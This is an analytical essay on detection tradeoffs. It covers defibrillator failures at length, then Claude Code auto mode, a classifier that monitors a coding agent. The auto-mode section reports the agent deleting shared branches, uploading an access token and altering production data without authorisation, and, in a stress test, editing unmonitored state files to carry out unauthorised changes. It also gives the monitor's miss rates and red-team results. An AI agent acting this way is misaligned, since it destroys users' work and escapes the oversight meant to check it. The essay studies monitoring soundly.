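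In Victoria, Australia, investigators attributed 13 of 56 deaths among people with defibrillators to device problems, which ranged from broken wires to VT below the rate limit. Reuters Health notes that the cases came from a forensic institute investigating sudden or unexplained deaths. Such deaths are more likely than others to involve a device failure.

Robert Hauser and colleagues searched MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's public database of problems with medical devices, for cases in which a normally functioning defibrillator left VT or VF untreated. Monkhouse and colleagues say that reports of such cases also rose between 2019 and 2023, faster than the number of implants. The timing is consistent with the spread of higher limits and longer delays, but also with doctors becoming more aware of the problem after 2017.

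MAUDE depends on people choosing to report. *When signals diverge, what MAUDE can and cannot tell us*, a commentary on another of Hauser's analyses, points out that reports vary in detail and may be duplicated. The database implied a rate of inappropriate shocks from conventional defibrillators of only 0.2% per device distributed, far below what other research has found. If reporting is that incomplete, a modest change in doctors' reporting habits could produce a large apparent trend.

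None of these sources gives the number needed to calculate a patient's risk.

| Evidence | Failures found | Compared with | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hospitals, 2015–2017 | 10 patients | No fixed group | Patients with the same settings, and their correctly treated emergencies |
| Two of those hospitals | 5 deaths | 47 deaths among device patients | Number of living patients and their settings |
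| Barts | 6 deaths | 21 devices read after death | Failures among patients whose devices nobody read |
| MADIT-CRT | 6 deaths | 24 devices read after sudden death | Emergencies that devices treated successfully |
| Victoria | 13 deaths | 56 defibrillators read | Deaths that the institute did not investigate |
| MAUDE | Rising reports | No fixed group | Unreported failures, and the number of emergencies |

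Thøgersen and colleagues reviewed every death among device patients at two hospitals and found that untreated VF accounted for five of 47, or 11%. That figure is a share of deaths, not of all device patients. In MADIT-RIT's high-rate group, 16 of 500 patients died. If untreated VF had caused 11% of those deaths, it would have killed about two patients, or 0.4% of the group. A trial of that size could not reliably distinguish two such deaths from none.

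### Why the evidence favours survivors

Monkhouse and colleagues argue that researchers usually test detection methods on recordings from patients who lived. If a device misses VF and the patient dies, that recording seldom reaches the researchers. This survivor bias makes the device look more sensitive than it is.

Suppose that 1,000 patients have a dangerous arrhythmia and the device misses 50 of them, a false-negative rate of 5%. If 40 of the 50 die and nobody reads their devices, while everyone else survives, researchers will find ten misses among 960 patients. The apparent false-negative rate is about 1%. In general, if m is the true rate and k is the share of missed patients who die without anyone reading the device,

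apparent false-negative rate = m(1 − k) / (1 − mk).

Fatal misses are less likely to appear in these recordings, so the device looks better when more of its misses are fatal. False alarms are much less affected, because a patient who receives a shock for atrial fibrillation usually survives and can report it. Engineers who adjust a device using these recordings will therefore see most of its false alarms but only some of its misses, and may set the threshold too high.

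Published accuracy figures also depend on how researchers decide what the true rhythm was. Klein and colleagues tested Wavelet, Medtronic's shape test, on 2,235 episodes from patients whose devices had no wire in the atrium. They found a sensitivity of 98.6%, meaning that the test missed 1.4% of VT. Most of the rhythms it rejected were relatively slow sinus tachycardias, and the device did not apply the test above 187 beats per minute. Frontera and colleagues, who could also use atrial signals to identify VT, found a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that 10% of VT was missed.

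That difference shows how much a reassuring sensitivity estimate can depend on the recordings available. It doesn't measure survivor bias directly, because the two studies used different episodes and different ways of establishing the rhythm. If fatal episodes were missing from both studies, the true sensitivity could be lower than either estimate.

Reading devices after death would help, but few health systems do it routinely. In the United Kingdom, staff may switch off a defibrillator before cremation without examining its memory. A specialist often has to travel to the mortuary, and the National Health Service has no code for recording the work. Delay can destroy evidence because later signals may overwrite the important episode, and cutting the wires creates electrical noise. Even large trials have had limited data. *Death with an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator*, a substudy of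 MADIT II, covered 44 cardiac deaths with device recordings among 746 recipients.

A recording of untreated VF doesn't prove that the device could have saved the patient. VF can begin after a heart failing from another cause has already stopped pumping blood. Monkhouse and colleagues recommend reading the device within 24 hours if possible, because its records of heart rate and activity may show whether the arrhythmia came first. They suggest remote downloads as the most practical method.

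### What the randomised trials can answer

Thøgersen and colleagues note that trials of the new settings reported no deaths from untreated VF among 6,414 patients. If investigators correctly identified the cause of every death, the true risk of such a death during the trials was probably below about 1 in 2,000. That condition is hard to meet, because MADIT-RIT alone left eight deaths unexplained, and the cause of others could have been missed if no one read the device.

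Total mortality avoids this problem because it includes patients who died after their device missed VF, whether or not anyone discovered the cause. Survivor bias in the recordings cannot hide a large increase in deaths in a randomised trial that follows all its patients. The pooled trials found lower mortality with less reactive settings. The size of the benefit is uncertain, but this is good evidence that the harm from missed arrhythmias did not outweigh the benefits for the patients and devices studied.

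Trial results are much weaker evidence for settings that no trial tested. A trial of a Boston Scientific device at 200 beats per minute cannot establish how a St. Jude device behaves at that limit, because the St. Jude device has a different counter, sensing and rule for ending episodes. An average benefit also does not show that every group benefits. Patients who have had a slow VT are at greater risk from a high limit, and the rate-limit trials largely excluded them.

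The case for going beyond a tested limit is also weaker than the case for adopting it. Moving from the old settings to the tested ones prevented a great deal of needless treatment. Little remains, so raising the limit further can prevent only a small amount more, while the added risk of missing VF is unknown. Stiles and colleagues are right to give trials more weight than anecdotes about the same settings, but the ten cases mostly concerned settings the trials had not tested.

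### Lowering the threshold when the signal weakens

One response is to keep the high limit but relax it when there are signs that the device's measurements are unreliable. *Novel ventricular tachyarrhythmia detection enhancement detects undertreated life-threatening arrhythmias* (Wilkoff, Sterns and colleagues, 2021) describes VF Therapy Assurance, an algorithm that Abbott developed for its newer devices.

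The device normally counts beats with closely spaced electrodes at the tip of the wire. The algorithm also monitors a second signal, recorded over a larger part of the heart. During a suspected arrhythmia, it checks this signal for consecutive beats smaller than 0.6 millivolts or gaps longer than two seconds, either of which may mean the device is missing beats. Consistent signals above 1 millivolt reset these warnings, so a brief disturbance does not activate the algorithm.

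It checks for these warnings when a normal count finishes or when 45 intervals pass without one finishing. It checks again if the device detects the arrhythmia a second time, or if a new episode begins within 15 intervals of the last one ending. These later checks are for cases where an ordinary counter would stall or the device would wrongly conclude that the arrhythmia had stopped.

If the warnings are present, the algorithm merges the heart-rate zones into one and lengthens the cut-off interval by 100 milliseconds, to at most 400, so a limit of 200 beats per minute becomes 150. The device also needs seven slow intervals instead of five to end the episode, and it goes straight to a shock, pacing only while it charges. In the inequality p > C / (B + C), a weak signal during a suspected arrhythmia raises p, which can justify acting at a lower measured rate.

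The team simulated the algorithm on 564,353 recordings from 20,000 devices. In 105 recordings, the algorithm added a shock or brought one forward by at least 30 seconds. Physicians judged that 86 of these showed real ventricular arrhythmias and 19 did not. Fifty-three devices (0.27%) gained appropriate shocks and 14 (0.07%) gained inappropriate ones. Five of the six devices that would have shocked an SVT had their shape test, or all their discriminators, switched off.

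Some of the additional shocks for real arrhythmias might have been unnecessary, because pacing could have worked or the rhythm could have ended by itself. Even if we count only the 44 devices with an arrhythmia that clearly needed a shock, the algorithm would be worthwhile if the benefit of a needed shock were more than about a third of the harm of a false one. Few patients would put the benefit lower than that.

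The simulation stopped at the moment of the shock, so it could not show how many patients would have survived. Four of the nine researchers worked for Abbott. The recordings came from devices that had stored an episode, so they leave out any VF that a device failed to record. *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* describes a woman whose device treated only rhythms of at least 222 beats per minute. The device misclassified her VF, and the algorithm corrected the error.

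The algorithm responds to poor sensing, so it would not help every patient whose VT stays below the limit. The VT of the man who died in his bedroom hovered around 200 beats per minute, and his device failed to treat it mainly because of where his doctors had set the limit. His device was also made by Medtronic, and Monkhouse and colleagues write that VF Therapy Assurance is still available only on Abbott devices.

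## False shocks caused by bad signals

Weak signals can hide VF from a defibrillator. Oversensing, in which the device counts signals that aren't heartbeats, causes the opposite error and can make a normal rhythm look lethal. A higher rate limit or a longer delay helps only if the device is counting real beats, because false signals can push the measured rate above any limit a doctor could safely set and keep it there.

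Bad signals cause a minority of false shocks. Fleeman and Aleong cite a study of 1,570 inappropriate shocks that attributed 8.5% to noise and other oversensing. More than half of those came from electrical interference outside the body, and 28% came from problems where the wire connects to the device. As better settings prevent more of the shocks for SVT, oversensing should cause a larger share of those that remain.

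### A broken wire that looks like fibrillation

The best-known case is the Sprint Fidelis, a thin lead (the insulated wire between the device and the heart) made by Medtronic. The company stopped distributing it in October 2007, after doctors had implanted about 268,000. Medtronic's letter to doctors, *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007), reported 665 confirmed fractures in returned leads. About 90% were in the conductors that sense the heartbeat and carry pacing pulses, and the rest were in those that carry the shock. The company thought fractures might have contributed to five deaths. Its later *Sprint Fidelis® Model 6949 Lead Performance* counted 13 such deaths.

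Birnie, Parkash and colleagues (2012) found a lead failure rate of nearly 17% at five years, while figures that Medtronic (2015) published for 21,500 leads imply about 9%. Current leads fail much less often, at about 0.28% a year in one comparison that Simpson and colleagues cite.

Removing every Fidelis lead would have been dangerous. The letter gave a rate of 1.4% to 7.3% for major complications from extraction, so most patients kept a lead that might break.

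In *Time course of oversensing and impedance changes*, Himes, Hoium and Swerdlow (2022) studied how a fracture develops by bending 39 leads of another Medtronic model in a salt bath, about 1.3 times a second. The broken ends of a conductor touch and separate as the lead bends, and each change in contact produces a small voltage that the device counts as a beat. Many of the resulting intervals are 130 milliseconds or shorter, equivalent to more than 460 beats per minute. Raising the rate limit from 200 to 250 beats per minute doesn't exclude signals that fast, and devices generally don't apply discriminators at such rates.

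Devices have long checked their leads by measuring impedance, the resistance to a small test current, which should be high if a wire is broken. This check often detects the damage too late. When the coil that runs to the lead's tip first cracked, the peaks in resistance averaged only 3.6 ohms, while a normal reading for a Fidelis lead is between 350 and 1,000 ohms. Even a complete break could give a normal reading once the bending stopped, because the broken ends were touching again.

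### The Lead Integrity Alert

In 2008 Medtronic released the Lead Integrity Alert, software that doctors could load into devices already in patients' chests. It looks for three signs of a lead fracture and triggers an alert when it finds two. The first is an abrupt change in impedance, up by 75% or down by 50% from its recent baseline. The second is at least 30 intervals of 130 milliseconds or less within three days. The third is two short bursts within 60 days in which the measured rate averages more than about 270 beats per minute.

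The alert then changes the detection count to 30 of 40 beats and sounds an alarm every four hours. It can also notify the clinic wirelessly. The longer count works because early noise tends to come in short bursts, which end before the count is complete. But it only delays false shocks. By the end of the bending tests, 16 of 17 leads produced almost continuous false signals, which would satisfy any practical beat count, so the patient needs a new lead. If real VF occurs before the lead is replaced, the longer count delays treatment by a few seconds. If a device already requires 30 of 40 beats, the alert adds only the warning.

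In the same tests, the alert's count of implausible signals gave a warning for 16 of the 17 leads before the device falsely detected VF. Impedance gave a warning for three. In the remaining lead, the first run of repeated false signals led directly to a false detection.

Several comparisons in patients had similar results. The largest, *Downloadable Software Algorithm Reduces Inappropriate Shocks Caused by Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Lead Fractures* (2010), compared patients with confirmed fractures who had the software with those who did not. *Lead integrity alert algorithm decreases inappropriate shocks* covers Fidelis patients in Minneapolis, and *Implementation of Lead Safety Recommendations* (van Rees, Borleffs and colleagues, 2010) covers those in Leiden. *Impact of lead detecting algorithms on inappropriate shocks* includes lead alerts from more than one manufacturer.

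| Patients whose lead failed | Inappropriate shocks with an alert | Inappropriate shocks without |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fractures | 38% of 213 | 70% of 213 |
| Minneapolis (shock was the first sign) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| Leiden | 1 of 4 | 11 of 19 (58%) |
| Several manufacturers | 3 of 35 (9%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

None of these studies assigned the alert at random. Doctors and patients also became more watchful after the 2007 letter, which probably helped the groups with the alert, since many of the failures in the other groups happened earlier. Still, the differences are large and the mechanism is well understood, so the alert very likely prevented many shocks. It also reduced the number of shocks in patients who were shocked anyway, from an average of 13 to three in Minneapolis.

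### What the alert missed, and who heard it

*Downloadable algorithm to reduce inappropriate shocks* (2008) tested the software on stored data, mostly from patients with Fidelis leads. The software gave at least three days' warning of inappropriate shocks in 76% of patients, compared with 55% for the best use of impedance alone. About a quarter of patients would have had less warning or none.

Three days' warning may not be enough. van Rees and colleagues cite a study in which an average of 5.3 days passed between an audible alarm and a check of the device. In Minneapolis, 8 of the 25 patients whose alarm went off did not immediately hear or recognise it, even though staff had demonstrated the sound. Wireless alerts don't depend on the patient hearing an alarm, and Fleeman and Aleong describe a closely monitored group in which clinics diagnosed 95% of lead failures before any complication.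 But a clinic can do little when the warning comes only minutes before the shocks, as happened to one Leiden patient whose alarm began five minutes before the first of 13 false shocks.

False alarms were rare in the 2008 data, at one per 372 patient-years, and 72% of alerts were for real fractures. The share of correct alerts was lower in a more ordinary population. In *Clinical performance of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead monitoring diagnostics*, Poole, Swerdlow and colleagues followed 4,942 patients with all of Medtronic's lead alerts switched on. The alerts caught all 48 lead failures, but only 39% of the 124 alerts were for a failed lead. Some of the drop may come from using more kinds of alert, though a lower base rate of lead failure would also reduce the share.

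A false alert matters less than a false shock. Nobody in the study had a lead replaced needlessly because of an alert unrelated to the lead system. In the inequality p > C / (B + C), the harm from a false alert (C) is a clinic visit and some worry, so a 39% chance of a real failure is ample reason to call the patient in. Two of the 34 patients with a failed sensing conductor still received inappropriate shocks, and the alerts caught only 14% of the leads that had moved out of place or pierced the heart.

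Oversensing can also stop a device from acting. In *Failure of Lead Integrity Alert to detect implantable cardioverter-defibrillator lead-system failure*, Kella and Stambler describe a 69-year-old man who depended on his device to pace his heart. The device mistook noise for natural beats and withheld pacing, and on one occasion his ventricles stopped for nine seconds. The lead integrity alert did not go off because it requires 30 implausibly short intervals within three days, and the device had counted 32 over five months. Lowering that requirement would have caught the fault but also caused more false alerts.

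### When the noise outlasts the filter

Newer devices can also check for noise at the moment of detection. They compare the signal they normally count with the second, wider one that VF Therapy Assurance also monitors. Real VF appears in both, whereas noise from a broken sensing conductor usually appears only in the first. St. Jude's version, SecureSense, withheld treatment in 231 of 238 recordings of sustained lead noise and still recognised all 853 recordings of real VT or VF, according to *Performance of an ICD algorithm to detect lead noise*. Like other tests on stored recordings, this one may under-represent fatal misses.

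The designer then has to decide how long the device may withhold treatment when it detects noise. Medtronic's noise-detection algorithm had a default limit of 45 seconds, because about 88% of noise episodes are shorter than that. *Turning a blind eye to the far field* (Tuohy, Ryan and Galvin, 2016) reports the death of a man in his thirties whose lead broke abruptly. The noise began as one-second bursts less than two hours before he died, and eventually continued for more than 15 minutes. His device identified it as noise, but a conflict with another algorithm cut the limit from 45 seconds to eight, and the device then began a series of full-strength shocks. The third shock caused real ventricular fibrillation, and the next three failed to stop it, after which the device had no shocks left.

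The conflict between the algorithms, which Medtronic later removed, probably made no difference, because the noise lasted far longer than 45 seconds. SecureSense has no time limit by default and might have withheld the shocks for as long as the noise continued. Without a limit, though, a device that wrongly labels VF as noise may never treat it. Tuohy and colleagues suggest that it would be better for the device to measure the lead's impedance when time runs out, and continue withholding treatment if the impedance had suddenly changed.

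### Counting one heartbeat twice

A subcutaneous defibrillator avoids the problem of a wire flexing inside the heart. Its lead runs under the skin beside the breastbone, and the device sits on the left side of the chest. It can't deliver ATP, and it senses the heart from further away.

Each heartbeat produces a sharp electrical spike as the ventricles contract and a slower T wave as they recover. When recorded from under the skin, the T wave can be nearly as large as the spike, and the device may count both. A person walking upstairs with a pulse of 110 then appears to have a rate of 220. A limit of 250 would prevent that shock, but not one at a pulse of 130, which the device would count as 260. Raising the limit enough to cover hard exercise would leave much real VF untreated.

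False shocks were common at first. In the American study that led to the device's approval, published in 2013, 13.1% of patients had one within about 11 months. In EFFORTLESS, a larger international registry, 8.1% had one in the first year.

Boston Scientific, which makes the device, then introduced SMART Pass, a filter that weakens slow signals such as the T wave while leaving the sharp spike largely intact. In 2018, Dominic Theuns and colleagues reported that 4.3% of 655 patients with an active filter had an inappropriate shock within a year, compared with 9.7% of 1,329 patients without one. The rate of appropriate shocks did not differ significantly between the groups. Filtering can also weaken VF signals, so SMART Pass switches itself off when the signal becomes too small. This restores sensitivity but brings back the risk of double counting.

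The UNTOUCHED trial, published in 2021, used a shock zone above 250 beats per minute and a zone from 200 to 250 in which the device applies discriminators first. Only 3.1% of its roughly 1,100 patients had an inappropriate shock in the first year. The trial had no control group and changed several things at once. Many patients had the filter, and all were meant to have the high zones. They also had weak hearts and no previous sustained arrhythmia. EFFORTLESS covered a younger and more varied group, whose faster pulses during exercise make double counting more dangerous.

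*Reduction in inappropriate therapies through device programming in subcutaneous implantable defibrillator patients* (Botto, Rordorf and colleagues, 2023) helps to separate the effects of the detection zones and the filter. Among 1,468 patients at 56 Italian centres, those whose devices had zones like those in the UNTOUCHED study were half as likely to receive an inappropriate shock (hazard ratio 0.50, confidence interval 0.25 to 0.98). The filter comparison suggests that the filter also halves the risk.

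| Change | Evidence | Apparent effect on inappropriate shocks |
|---|---|---|
| SMART Pass filter | Patients with and without it, not randomised | 9.7% to 4.3% in a year |
| Higher rate zones | Patients with and without them, not randomised | About half, but possibly almost none |
| Patient selection | No direct comparison | Unknown |

If the two halvings were real and independent, they would reduce EFFORTLESS's 8.1% to about 2%, slightly below what UNTOUCHED found. The filter and the zones could therefore explain the whole improvement without patient selection. This calculation is rough because doctors chose who got the filter and the higher zones, and may have chosen patients at lower risk.

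As in other defibrillators, the higher zones leave VT below 200 beats per minute untreated. Botto and colleagues found no effect on appropriate or ineffective shocks, but neither count would include an untreated arrhythmia.

PRAETORIAN is the main randomised comparison of subcutaneous and ordinary defibrillators. It enrolled 849 patients and reported in 2020, after a median follow-up of about four years. Inappropriate shocks affected 9.7% of the subcutaneous group and 7.3% of the ordinary group (hazard ratio 1.43, confidence interval 0.89 to 2.30). The usual cause was miscounted heart signals in the subcutaneous group and SVT in the ordinary group. Lead problems were much rarer in the subcutaneous group (1.4% against 6.6%). Enrolment ended in January 2017, so most patients received their device before the filter was available, and the trial probably overstates how often current subcutaneous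 devices give false shocks. More patients died in the subcutaneous group (83 against 68). Chance could easily explain that difference, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest increase in missed arrhythmias.

A filter designed for T waves won't remove every bad signal. *Sense-B-noise* (2022) describes six patients whose subcutaneous devices shocked them because of a previously unknown fault. The signal intermittently overloaded the sensing circuit, the spike marking each heartbeat shrank, and the disturbance disappeared after the shock.

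### The extravascular device

Medtronic's extravascular defibrillator places the lead under the breastbone, outside the heart and veins but close enough to deliver ATP. In its pivotal trial, the most common cause of false shocks was counting signals from the atria. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Medtronic shares latest Enlighten and LEADR study results at APHRS 2025* reports that 5.5% of patients with the commercial device had an inappropriate shock within six months, compared with 8.1% in the pivotal trial. Patients were not randomised between the two groups, so the improvement could come from better programming, more practised surgeons or different patients. Even the 5.5% rate is higher than the 3.1% in UNTOUCHED over a full year.

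Medtronic also says the device effectively treated every spontaneous lethal arrhythmia that the study recorded.

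## Claude Code auto mode: a classifier that blocks an AI agent's actions

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the AI model Claude carries it out by reading and editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Some commands can do lasting damage. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents at Anthropic in which the agent deleted shared branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal cluster and tried to alter a production database.

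Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or file change. In March 2026 Anthropic released a preview of auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August. It is a runtime monitor, and its task is easier than a defibrillator's in two ways. It checks each action before it runs, so nothing gets worse during the check. A mistaken refusal also does much less harm than a shock, because the agent can usually try something else.

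### From proposed action to refusal

Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without the classifier's review. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect and reverse those edits with version control, software that records changes. The classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions that run programs), web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

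The review has two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and its instructions are to "err on the side of blocking". The action runs unless this stage flags it, in which case the second stage examines the same material again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. Most actions clear the first stage, so the slower second stage runs on only a minority of them.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and it removed the output because a file or web page might contain hostile instructions. In tests, the classifier was worse at catching overreach when it received both. Also removing the user's messages gave the fewest misses, but the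 classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Because of this choice, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up or invented the name of a computing job that the user never mentioned. This matters because the classifier has to judge whether the user authorised an action as well as whether it is dangerous. For example, deleting a folder is fine if the user asked for it.

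### What the second stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions. It measured false negatives on 52 real cases of overreach that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards.

| | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage can release an action that the first stage flagged but cannot block one that the first stage cleared. It therefore cannot raise the false-positive rate or lower the false-negative rate. These figures imply that it released about 95% of the harmless actions and 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had flagged. Unlike a defibrillator's discriminator, the second stage has no new information and only reasons longer about the same text.

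The false-negative rate is uncertain because it was measured on only 52 cases. A rate of 17% means nine misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% is not a whole number of cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Three or four misses would give an interval of roughly 2% to 18%. The false-positive rate for the two stages combined is much more certain, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%.

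The 52 cases also include only overreach that somebody noticed. If unnoticed cases are harder for the classifier to catch too, its true false-negative rate is higher than the measured rate. Tests similarly overestimate a defibrillator's sensitivity when the recordings leave out fatal misses.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to a force push, which overwrites the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Its current documentation sets a stricter standard for lifting a block, under which a user who says "you can force-push" must also name the branch.

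Suppose, with an invented base rate, that one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the classifier reviews 100,000 actions.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | About 8,490 | About 400 |
| Dangerous actions missed | About 7 | 17 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | About 93 | 83 |
| Share of blocks that are justified | 1.1% | 17% |

The second stage prevents about 8,090 false blocks and misses about ten more dangerous actions, so each extra miss buys about 780 fewer false blocks. In general, if d is the share of actions that are dangerous, f₁ and m₁ are the first stage's false-positive and false-negative rates, and f₂ and m₂ are those of both stages together, then

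false blocks avoided per extra miss = (1 − d)(f₁ − f₂) / [d(m₂ − m₁)].

Each extra miss would come with about 7,800 fewer false blocks if one action in 10,000 were dangerous, but only 77 fewer if one in 100 were. The small sample makes these figures more uncertain. Five or six extra misses among 52 cases are compatible with a true increase of 4 to 23 percentage points, so if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, each extra miss could come with between 350 and 1,900 fewer false blocks.

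### Why false blocks are tolerable

When the classifier blocks an action, the session continues, and the agent receives a refusal and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. Anthropic argues that this makes false positives tolerable because each one requires only a single retry, whereas ending the session every time would ruin long tasks.

Because a refusal does little harm, C is small in the inequality p > C / (B + C), so the system can block on fairly weak evidence. With both stages, only 17% of the blocks in the example are justified, but blocking is still worthwhile if preventing one dangerous action outweighs the harm of about five false blocks.

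The same reasoning seems to favour using the first stage alone. If a retry takes ten seconds, 780 retries take a little over two hours. Adding the second stage would then do more harm than good whenever a missed action did more than about two hours' worth of damage, as losing a production database certainly would.

But false blocks become more harmful when there are many of them. Some leave the agent with no way to finish the task, and frequent ones give users a reason to switch the classifier off, just as false shocks give patients a reason to have their defibrillators turned off. In the example, if the first stage ran alone and its false blocks led users to switch the classifier off for more than about 11% of the work, more dangerous actions would get through than with both stages running.

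### Counting blocks in a session

Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, one allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the session total. The VT counter in a Medtronic defibrillator similarly resets after one long interval. Users cannot change either of auto mode's limits.

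The two stages together would wrongly block an average of twenty in every 5,000 harmless actions. The first stage alone would wrongly block about twenty in every 235, so it would interrupt the user far more often.

False blocks are probably not independent, because Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, so it may block the agent's next attempt for the same mistaken reason. If they were independent, three in a row would be extremely rare at a rate of 0.4%. Three blocks in a row could mean either that the agent keeps overreaching or that the classifier keeps making the same mistake, and a person is well placed to tell which.

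When auto mode was first released, a run with no person present ended once it reached either limit. Anthropic has since changed this so that the agent keeps working, though the blocked action still does not run. The change makes a series of false blocks less disruptive, but it also removes a limit on how often an overreaching agent can try again. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would succeed 43% of the time. The chance is probably lower for repeated attempts at the same thing, because the classifier is likely to classify them the same way.

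Claude Code also blocks an action when the classifier fails to return a usable answer. For commands that would delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, it prompts the user in the terminal and blocks the command if nobody answers within two minutes. The safety timers on some defibrillators do the opposite and deliver treatment when time runs out, because a patient in VF can't wait the way a deletion can wait for the user to return.

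### Do people catch more?

Anthropic built auto mode partly because of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many permission prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's March account reports that users approved 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These figures are weak evidence of carelessness, because most proposed actions are harmless. If one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, but people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

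Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though approving it had no real effect. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

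| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, although people who approve prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

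The setting probably made people look worse than they are, because the testers had none of their own code or data at risk and could reasonably have assumed that the environment was safe. Even so, people working on their own projects would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the classifier. Anthropic also did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked, and a reviewer can catch most dangerous commands by refusing nearly everything. Auto mode's low false-positive rate in March makes that an unlikely explanation for its score.

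Many users had already stopped reviewing commands before auto mode became the default, so for them the realistic alternative to auto mode is often no review at all. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts disabled. About half of active command-line users had written rules pre-approving some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%.

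Anthropic also compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode ones. The comparison supports the experiment's findings but doesn't show how much harm auto mode prevented, because users chose their own mode and the flagging may have worked differently for the two groups.

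Anthropic also argues, less convincingly, that blocks in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, are evidence that the classifier is useful. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block, so false blocks alone could account for the Gusto figure.

### A stress test on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 requests that left some doubt about what the agent was allowed to change. The tasks were deleting old code branches and stored files, cancelling computing jobs, and restarting services. One request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when the system also contained similar jobs that the agent was supposed to leave alone.

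A fixed rule determined which items each request authorised. An AI model applied this rule to the agent's 253 changes, and a person who checked 50 of the model's judgements agreed with 44. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unauthorised changes, or 81% (confidence interval 74% to 87%), and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised changes, or 20%.

Different tests of auto mode have produced very different false-negative rates:

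| Dangerous cases | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Generated attempts to send data out (March) | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands shown to testers (August) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real overreach at Anthropic (March) | 52 | 17% |
| Overreach on ambiguous requests (April) | 142 | 81% |

Of the last two rows, the stress test has much higher rates of both kinds of error. A different trigger threshold would have lowered one rate while raising the other, so the classifier had more trouble telling harmless actions from dangerous ones there.

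That is unsurprising, because Ji and colleagues deliberately designed the test with authorised and unauthorised targets close together. A command to cancel the wrong job looks almost identical to a command to cancel the right one, and the list of jobs that would distinguish them is in the output that Anthropic hides from the classifier. The researchers say their figure is not directly comparable to Anthropic's 17% because the latter comes from accidental overreach in ordinary work.

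Another 51 misses were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier never reviews. When the agent could not find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file that recorded the state of the simulated system. On many real systems, changing a local record would not delete the stored object it describes, so the test may exaggerate this problem. The test is more realistic for teams that control their servers through configuration files. Even without these edits, the classifier missed 64 of 91 overreaching actions (70%), so the edits explain only a small part of the difference from Anthropic's result.

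The tasks that involved deleting stored files produced 78 of the 115 misses. Leaving them out lowers the overall rate to 64%, still far above 17%. The researchers tested one agent model and ran each request once, so the exact percentage would probably change in a repeat. But the classifier's difficulty with this kind of request seems real.

Auto mode was more likely to block actions when the request concerned a production system or another high-impact target. The share of overreach it missed (the false-negative rate) fell from 88% to 75%, but the share of legitimate work it blocked (the false-positive rate) rose from 9% to 35%. This resembles the effect of lowering a trigger threshold. The agent safely finished 32.8% of all tasks with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a small net benefit.

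Missing information also seems to explain a later result from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In its tests, 62.7% of tasks with a hidden danger still ended in harm under auto mode, although the classifier was another company's model.

More information can help the classifier miss fewer attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode against deliberate attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context about the environment it was protecting. The false-negative rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

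In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. That result shows little about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when the permission checks were off.

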